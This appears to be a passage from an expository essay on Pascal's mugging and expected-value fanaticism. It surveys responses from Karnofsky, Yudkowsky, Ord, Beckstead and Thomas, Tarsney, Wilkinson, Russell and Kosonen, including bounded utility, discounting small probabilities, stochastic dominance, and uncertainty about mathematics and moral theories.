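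In the comments on Karnofsky's post, the philosopher Toby Ord objected that the right prior for a case like Pascal's mugging isn't normal, even on a logarithmic scale. Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, replied that his conclusion doesn't depend on the prior having thin tails. In his example, a donor considers a donation that might save 10^50 lives. Her best guess is that it has a one in a million chance of working, which gives 10^44 expected lives, but she thinks the right figure could be anywhere from about 0 to 10^49. She also has a view of what donations usually achieve, which allows for extreme results. Because her estimate for this donation is spread evenly over an enormous range, combining it with her usual view barely changes that view.

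However, Karnofsky works with medians in this example, because very heavy tails make the means unrealistically high. He thinks the same conclusion holds for means but gives no worked example. This is a serious gap, because an expected value is a mean. A project with one chance in 10^20 of saving 10^30 lives has a median of zero lives saved and a mean of ten billion.

Corrections like this are useful for ordinary choices. Someone who picks the highest of many rough estimates will tend to pick one that is too high, a problem known as the *optimizer's curse*. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes the same remedy of combining each estimate with a prior before choosing. According to GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, the organisation makes sceptical adjustments to the main inputs of its models, such as the measured benefits of vitamin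 A supplements.

### Penalising computing time or memory

In *Pascal’s Mugging*, Yudkowsky considered changing Solomonoff's prior to penalise programs that need a lot of time or memory. Suppose a program of L bits that runs for T steps gets a weight of 2^−L / T. Simulating N people takes at least N steps, so a program that does this adds at most 2^−L × N/N = 2^−L lives to the expected total.

A penalty on memory has to be much steeper, because a program could simulate N people one after another in the same memory, and counting them takes only about log₂ N bits. Dividing the program's weight by the memory it uses would hardly offset a stake of 3↑↑↑3 lives, so the weight would have to fall exponentially as memory increases.

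Yudkowsky called such penalties a "hack" that solves the problem, but doubted that explanations that need more computation are less likely to be true. He asked whether, under such a prior, he should think the galaxies are "tiny lights on a painted backdrop" because that would take less memory to compute.

The strength of this objection depends on the penalty. Suppose that simulating a hundred billion galaxies takes 10^11 times as many steps as simulating one galaxy and drawing the rest as a backdrop. If each program's weight is divided by its running time, the backdrop is more probable only if its program is less than about 37 bits longer than the full simulation's. That is under five typed characters, and a convincing backdrop would probably need more, so a reasoner could still believe that the other galaxies are real.

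It is harder to keep quantum physics probable. With known methods, exactly simulating a thousand interacting particles on an ordinary computer can take around 2^1000 steps. A crude imitation would then be more probable even if its program were almost a thousand bits longer. For a gram of matter, which contains more than 10^22 atoms, the imitation's program could be longer than every book ever written and still be more probable. Yudkowsky worries that, by this reasoning, he should believe he is living in a rough simulation of his own mind. Experiments couldn't correct this belief if the simulation reproduced their results.

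A penalty on computing time makes an enormous universe improbable, whether or not anyone can affect it. The leverage penalty doesn't have this problem, because someone who accepts it can believe in an enormous universe as long as she doesn't think its fate depends on her.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

An argument for a tiny probability may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. If X is a catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

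P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, she thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. Her overall probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

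The formula is a weighted average, so it always moves the argument's figure towards the probability the reader would assign without the argument. The table keeps both of the reader's one-in-a-thousand figures fixed and varies the argument's figure.

| Probability according to the argument | Probability after allowing for a flaw |
| --- | --- |
| 0.000000001 | 0.000001001 |
| 0.1 | 0.099901 |
| 0.999999999 | 0.999001 |

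The middle figure hardly changes. At the top, the probability of the catastrophe rises about a thousandfold. At the bottom, the probability that the catastrophe doesn't happen rises from one in a billion to about one in a thousand. Very small probabilities tend to rise because almost any fallback probability is higher.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10^−40. Suppose his argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the disaster has a probability of 10^−20 if it is flawed. The overall probability is then about 10^−23, which is still extremely small but 10^17 times the stated limit.

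Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds: the theory may be inadequate, the model may apply it badly, or the calculation may contain a mistake. They estimate that a simple calculation has about a one in a thousand chance of containing a mistake. They base this partly on hospital records, in which about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error. A calculation with twenty such steps would have about a 2% chance of containing a mistake.

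Whether a calculation contains a mistake is a mathematical fact, so uncertainty about it is logical uncertainty. If the calculated probability is very small, the reader's credence that the calculation contains a mistake may matter more than the result.

The same allowance undermines attempts to lower the probability of the mugger's threat. Suppose the reasoner accepts the leverage penalty but thinks there is a one in a million chance that the argument for it is unsound. If the argument is unsound, she would give the mugger's claim about 3↑↑↑3 people a credence of 10^−20. Her overall credence is then at least 10^−26, and the stake again dominates the expected value. A small credence that Karnofsky's prior should have much heavier tails, or that programs needing a lot of computation deserve no penalty, has the same effect.

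Karnofsky and Yudkowsky both resist this kind of reasoning. In the comments on his 2011 post, Karnofsky criticised the method in Ord's paper because it can make an extravagant claim look conservative, much as the flat 99.99% discount does. He later pointed out that he wouldn't offer million-to-one odds against a flying spaghetti monster being behind his head, since he could lose so much. This doesn't mean he gives the monster a one in a million chance. If two million incompatible claims each had a credence of one in a million, the total would be 2, when it can't exceed 1. Yudkowsky similarly argues that people's general tendency to make mistakes can't raise the probability of every strange claim.

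These replies show that a reasoner can't give every extravagant claim a credence of one in a million, but they don't show that her credence in the mugger's claim should be as low as one in 3↑↑↑3. Probabilities under Solomonoff's prior also add up to no more than 1, yet the claim's probability is far higher than one in 3↑↑↑3. If she has even a tiny credence that Solomonoff's prior is right and the leverage penalty is wrong, the mugger's payoff again dominates her expected-value calculation.

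*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends being extremely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken, a response that critics call dogmatic. It argues that this is the most promising way to justify keeping one's wallet, although a penalty on large payoffs would still allow some long-shot gambles.

More arguments can make such confidence easier to justify. Ord and colleagues note that two independent arguments are less likely to both be flawed than one is alone. If each has a one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. But reducing the chance to one in 3↑↑4 would take about 1.2 trillion such arguments, and for one in 3↑↑↑3 the number of arguments would be too large to write out.

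## Choosing when expected value is undefined or ruled by tiny probabilities

If lowering the credence can't reliably offset a stake of 3↑↑↑3 lives, a reasoner who wants to keep her five dollars has to change her decision rule. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) prove in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every rule has a serious drawback. Their argument uses only finite prizes and simple gambles.

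### Fifty thousand good trades

A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999. Next he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the chance of getting it by 0.1%.

| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
| --- | --- | --- |
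| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 10^10 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.000045 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | 2 × 10^−22 |

Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, so a reasoner who maximises expected years accepts them all and almost certainly dies that night. Stopping after ten trades would have given her a 99% chance of ten billion years.

Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory for ranking such gambles must be timid, reckless or intransitive. Under a *timid* theory, sometimes no increase in a prize can make up for a tiny drop in its probability. Under a *reckless* theory, any sure good is worse than an arbitrarily small chance of some larger finite good. Recklessness is almost the same as fanaticism. Under an *intransitive* theory, each ticket in a series can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

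The proof uses the devil's method. If a theory isn't timid, a large enough increase in the prize always makes up for a slight drop in probability. A finite number of slight drops can take the probability from certainty to any positive value, however small. If "better than" is transitive, the gamble at the end is better than the sure thing at the start, so the theory is reckless.

Beckstead and Thomas say little about giving up transitivity. Someone who prefers each new ticket to the last, but also prefers the first ticket to the final one, could pay for every trade and end up with the ticket she started with. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that nobody can refuse all fanatical gambles without accepting cyclic preferences like these, violating a minimal dominance principle, or denying that every outcome could be better or worse.

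Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* (2025) surveys the main alternatives to fanaticism. Her examples involve uncertainty about events, so applying the alternatives to doubts about mathematics means extending them.

### Putting a ceiling on utility

If utility has a ceiling, the devil's offers stop being attractive once the prize is close to it. Kosonen notes that the standard axioms for maximising expected utility typically require some ceiling. The axioms don't set its level, which has to come from the reasoner's own preferences. Suppose she would give up saving one life for a one in 10^12 chance of a sufficiently good outcome, but not for any smaller chance of anything. Then no outcome is worth more than 10^12 times as much to her as saving one life.

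One formula with this ceiling gives saving n lives a utility of

nB / (n + B), where B = 10^12.

Saving a million people is worth 999,999 lives, almost the same as without a ceiling. Saving 10^12 people is worth half the ceiling B, and saving 3↑↑↑3 people is worth almost exactly B. A one in 10^20 chance of saving 3↑↑↑3 people is therefore worth about a hundred-millionth of a life, so she can keep her five dollars.

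This removes most of the need to evaluate the stake. To know that a stake is worth almost B, she only needs a proof that it is far larger than 10^12, and such proofs exist for 3↑↑↑3 and BB(6). She doesn't need to know whether BB(6) is larger than 3↑↑↑↑3. Mistakes in her mathematical credences also matter less, because a misplaced credence of one in a million can add at most a million lives to her total.

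She still needs mathematics if the stake might be small. Computers have checked Goldbach's conjecture up to 4 × 10^18, so the mugger's Goldbach threat is to either nobody or more than 10^18 people. If she puts a floor of −B on losses, the loss in the second case is within one part in four million of the floor, and her choice depends on her credence in the conjecture. The two ways of adding up a logical inductor's limiting credences still disagree, but with the floor they give expected losses of zero and δB instead of zero and infinity, where δ is her limiting credence that a counterexample exists.

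The ceiling also creates problems. Suppose ten billion happy years would bring a person extremely close to it. Beckstead and Thomas compare two gambles on a fair coin. The first gives ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The extra years can add so little value that the extra second of misery outweighs them, so the first gamble comes out better.

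The value of helping people here also depends on how many happy people live elsewhere. Under the formula above, if 10^15 happy people already live in distant galaxies, saving a million people here adds about as much utility as saving one person would in an otherwise empty universe. Her uncertainty about how many people live elsewhere can change her choices, although they would stay the same if all her options lost value in the same proportion.

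Beckstead and Thomas illustrate this with a utopia whose historians are almost certain that the past was wonderful. Suppose the official history includes 10^18 happy lives, and there is a one in a million chance that it was fabricated and the past added no value overall. One policy modestly benefits all ten billion people alive if the official history is true. Another gives the same benefit to 100,000 people, but only if the history was fabricated. With B = 10^12, each benefit counts for about 10^−12 of its usual amount under the official history, so the first policy scores 10^10 × 10^−12 = 0.01. The second scores about 10^5 × 10^−6 = 0.1, so a ceiling meant to prevent long shots leads to choosing one.

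Kosonen adds that a very high ceiling still leads to choices that seem fanatical. Even with a ceiling of B = 10^12, a one in 10^11 chance of saving 3↑↑↑3 people is worth more than saving nine people for certain. Bradley Monton objects to any ceiling on moral value, arguing that each additional orphan's wellbeing matters just as much as that of the orphans already counted. Baker (2024) agrees with him in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*.

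### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, quote Nicholas Smith's modern version, that for any lottery there is some positive ε such that a rational agent "need not consider outcomes of that lottery of probability less than ε". Monton defends a similar view. In the simplest form, the agent assumes that very improbable outcomes won't happen and maximises expected utility over the rest. The agent then ignores the mugger's threat, however many arrows the mugger adds.

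Rules that ignore improbable outcomes face a difficulty because the probability of an outcome depends on how finely one describes it. Suppose an agent ignores outcomes with a probability below one in a million, and the devil offers ten happy years if a coin lands heads. The chance of "ten happy years" is 1/2. But if twenty more coin tosses settle trivial details of those years, each full description has a probability of about one in two million, so the agent ignores every version of the prize. If the prize is instead a random length of time between zero and one year, every exact length has probability 0.

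Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by grouping outcomes by value. In *tail discounting*, a payoff counts as extreme if the chance of doing at least that well, or at least that badly, is below the threshold. The agent averages over the other payoffs and uses the extreme ones only to break ties. Trivial details no longer matter, because all versions of the ten happy years have nearly the same value. Tail discounting cuts off a fixed share of the probability, while Wilkinson's trimming rule lets that share shrink towards zero.

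Choices near the threshold are still strange. If the probability of creating 10^80 lives is a trillionth of a percent below the threshold, that chance is no better than a chance of creating one life that is slightly above it. And if the threshold is 0.00001, then for any sure good, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize is better. Beckstead and Thomas mention that a vague threshold might help.

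A gamble may seem absurd for reasons other than its small probability. Hájek and Jackson describe a case of Kaczmarek's in which a warlord has a medicine that could save millions of lives and will release it, in exchange for a wallet, if it snows in Los Angeles next week. Snow there is extremely unlikely, but handing over the wallet seems more reasonable than it does with the mugger. Hájek and Jackson also report an argument by Kosonen that discounting small probabilities exposes an agent to a series of trades that is certain to lose money.

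Mathematical claims make it harder to avoid describing outcomes finely. Suppose a patron promises to save as many people as the number formed by the last ten digits of 3↑↑↑3. A reasoner who hasn't worked out the digits might give each of the 10^10 possibilities a credence of 10^−10. Under the simplest rule, with a threshold of one in a million, she would ignore them all. Tail discounting gives a sensible estimate of about five billion lives. The digits are 2464195387, and a short program can find them almost at once.

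That number is provable, so a logically omniscient reasoner would give it a credence of 1, and the threshold would never apply. But a real reasoner can't use the omniscient credence without knowing the answer, so a usable threshold has to apply to the credence she has now, even if this sometimes makes her ignore a theorem. Before applying it, she should therefore consider whether a quick calculation would settle the matter, because checking a claim will seem pointless once she has set her credence in it to zero. Hájek and Jackson say that nobody should have a credence of 0 or 1 in Goldbach's conjecture, given our cognitive limitations, so rounding small credences to zero is safer as a rule for choice than as a belief.

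A threshold also magnifies inconsistencies. If the threshold is one in a million and a reasoner gives two equivalent claims credences just above and just below it, she may let the first determine her choice and ignore the second. A threshold can also hide the risk of error in a long proof. If each of a million steps independently has a one in two million chance of being wrong, a reasoner who ignores each risk separately will treat the proof as certain, although the chance of at least one error is about 39%.

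Kosonen discusses a related rule, *knowledge-based discounting*, in which the agent excludes whatever she knows won't happen and maximises expected utility over the rest. If she knows the mugger is lying, she ignores his threat. But in mathematics, the rule depends on what she counts as knowing. If that includes everything that follows from the axioms she knows, the rule requires logical omniscience. If it includes only what she has worked out, a false claim that she hasn't refuted can still dominate her decision.

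### Comparing chances at every level

We can sometimes rank gambles without calculating their expected values. One option *stochastically dominates* another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely to. For example, an equal chance of saving one or three lives dominates an equal chance of saving one or two. This test also ranks the Altadena game above the Pasadena game, which expected value can't do.

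In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) proposes stochastic dominance as a general decision theory, under which an agent may choose any option that no other option dominates. This seems to permit almost anything. For example, saving one life for certain doesn't dominate a 10% chance of saving eleven, or vice versa, so the agent may choose either.

But her uncertainty about the rest of the universe can create dominance. In an example adapted from Kosonen's, a distant planet has an unknown number of happy people. There is a 10% chance that it has none, and a 9% chance of each number from one to ten. It has none exactly when the gamble pays off. The table adds the people on the planet to those the agent saves.

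| Total number of people | Chance with the sure life | Chance with the gamble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 1 | 100% | 100% |
| At least 2 | 90% | 91% |
| At least 6 | 54% | 55% |
| At least 11 | 9% | 10% |

The gamble now gives the better chance of reaching every level from two to eleven, so Tarsney's theory requires choosing it. Tarsney's own result doesn't depend on this convenient link between the planet and the gamble. If background uncertainty is large enough, dominance and expected value lead to the same choice in many ordinary decisions.

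If the chance is one in 10^20 instead of 10%, the same construction needs far more background uncertainty, with a range of about 10^20 possible populations. An agent whose uncertainty is narrower may refuse the mugger, but she may also pay him, which is why Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, calls Tarsney's rejection of fanaticism "half-hearted". If her uncertainty about the universe is large enough, as Wilkinson's model of spreading life suggests it could be, dominance may require her to take the long shot.

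Incoherent credences can make the dominance test misleading. The reasoner gave credences of 0.5 and 0.500001 to the two equivalent tickets on a digit of π, so the second appears to dominate the first, and she must prefer it. But if even one person must die for her to take the second ticket, its worst result is worse than the first ticket's, and it no longer dominates. Dominance alone therefore allows her to refuse the enormous sacrifice that expected value recommended. Enough background uncertainty would weaken this protection, because dominance would then tend to reproduce the expected-value verdict, including its error.

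She also can't use dominance to choose between stopping a threat to BB(6) people and stopping one to 3↑↑↑↑3 people if she is unsure which number is larger. She may choose either, although a logically omniscient reasoner would know which option was better, and a proof might later show it.

### Accepting the long shot

Wilkinson (2020, *In defence of fanaticism*) argues that fanaticism is easier to accept than to deny, because anyone who denies it must either be absurdly sensitive to tiny changes in a gamble or let irrelevant uncertainty affect their choices.

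Beckstead and Thomas have a similar argument. Suppose one option creates many happy lives with probability p, and another creates a few with a much smaller probability q. The first is clearly better. Suppose also that a distant galaxy, which nobody here can affect, contains a few happy lives in exactly the cases where the first option succeeds. Across the whole universe, the first option then gives many lives with probability p, and the second gives a few with the slightly higher probability p + q. If the distant galaxy makes no difference to the choice, the first option is still better, so a large enough prize makes up for a slight drop in probability. This is the step that leads through the devil's trades to recklessness.

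Russell traces this argument to *Separability*, the principle that uncertainty about unaffected places never changes which option is better. He shows that Separability conflicts with stochastic dominance if lives count equally wherever they are. His example uses a St Petersburg game that creates 2, 4, 8, … happy lives, and a slightly worse game that creates 1, 3, 7, … with the same probabilities. The first game is better than the second by dominance, so Separability implies that playing the first both here and in a distant galaxy is better than playing the second in both places.

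However, the two worse games can depend on the same coin tosses. Someone tosses a penny once and a dime until it lands heads. If the penny lands heads, the worse game here creates one life, and the worse game in the galaxy creates one life fewer than twice the better game's prize. If the penny lands tails, the two games swap results.

| First heads on the dime | 1st toss | 2nd toss | 3rd toss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
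| Better game in both places | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8 + 8 = 16 |
| Worse games, penny heads | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 + 15 = 16 |
| Worse games, penny tails | 3 + 1 = 4 | 7 + 1 = 8 | 15 + 1 = 16 |

The totals are always the same, so neither pair can be better. If we keep dominance and count lives equally everywhere, we have to reject separability. A version restricted to gambles with finitely many outcomes avoids the contradiction and still supports fanaticism, but Russell sees no obvious reason to accept it that wouldn't also support the full version. Kosonen points to another restricted version, defended by Wilkinson, that covers only uncertainty independent of the agent's options. It also supports fanaticism, and Russell's example doesn't contradict it because the games in that example share coins.

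Wilkinson's other argument concerns the ancient Indus Valley, about which historians know little. Suppose a long shot is not better than a safe option. If we are uncertain in the right way about how many good lives people led in the valley, the long shot combined with those lives can still dominate the safe option combined with them. But if known facts about distant lives don't affect the choice, the long shot would no longer be better, whatever historians discovered. Wilkinson thinks a rational person shouldn't need years of research to reach a judgement that every possible discovery would support.

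Russell replies that fanaticism violates the same principle. Suppose a second St Petersburg game creates one more life than the first at every stage. The second game is better by dominance. But a fanatic would prefer a fresh chance at the first game to any finite number of lives the second produces. Kosonen shows how this preference can lose her money. The fanatic holds the second game and knows that once she sees the result, she will pay $100 to swap it for the first. She pays $50 now to prevent that swap, even though she could have kept the second game for free by refusing every offer.

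A similar conflict arises when the only uncertainty is about an unfinished calculation. A fanatic whose credences make the expected value of BB(6) infinite will value a promise to save BB(6) people above saving any finite number of lives. She also knows that BB(6) is finite, so any proof of its value would lower her valuation of the promise, but she can't lower it in advance.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that recklessness also leads to an obsession with infinite payoffs, since any chance of an infinite good is at least as attractive as the same chance of an enormous finite one. They imagine a civilisation that can either build a utopia or spend its resources looking for a way to produce infinite value. The civilisation grows more confident that the search is hopeless but is never certain, so it never builds the utopia.

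Russell shows that a weaker principle about learning, limited to questions with finitely many possible answers, supports fanaticism about either good or bad outcomes when combined with other plausible assumptions. He draws no final conclusion about fanaticism and considers every consistent position strange, including bounded utility.

### Being unsure which rule is right

Suppose a reasoner favors bounded utility but has a 1% credence in a moral theory with unbounded utility. If she handles moral uncertainty by taking an expected value across theories, her overall utility is 99% of a bounded utility plus 1% of an unbounded one, which is unbounded. Beckstead and Thomas derive a more general version of this result from the axioms of expected utility and the assumption that she follows her theories whenever they all agree. Any credence in a reckless theory then makes her own preferences reckless,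 just as a small credence in Solomonoff's prior undid the leverage penalty.

Baker examines this problem for *maximising expected choiceworthiness*, a rule that averages the strength of moral reasons across theories. A ceiling would help only if every theory the decision-maker takes seriously had one. Baker argues that nobody can be certain that rational utilities are always bounded and that moral theories must be too. Another option is to follow whichever theory the decision-maker finds most probable. Beckstead and Thomas note that this avoids the problem but ignores how much is at stake according to the other theories.

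Birnbaum (2025), in *Against being fanatical*, suggests letting a theory have exceptions for extreme cases where following it would conflict too strongly with our intuitions. He treats simplicity as one virtue of a theory to weigh against others. A reasoner could then use expected value for charities and insurance but refuse the mugger. She would still need to recognise extreme cases. If a mugger threatens one person for every step that a certain program takes before halting, she may be unable to tell whether the threat is ordinary or enormous without running the program.
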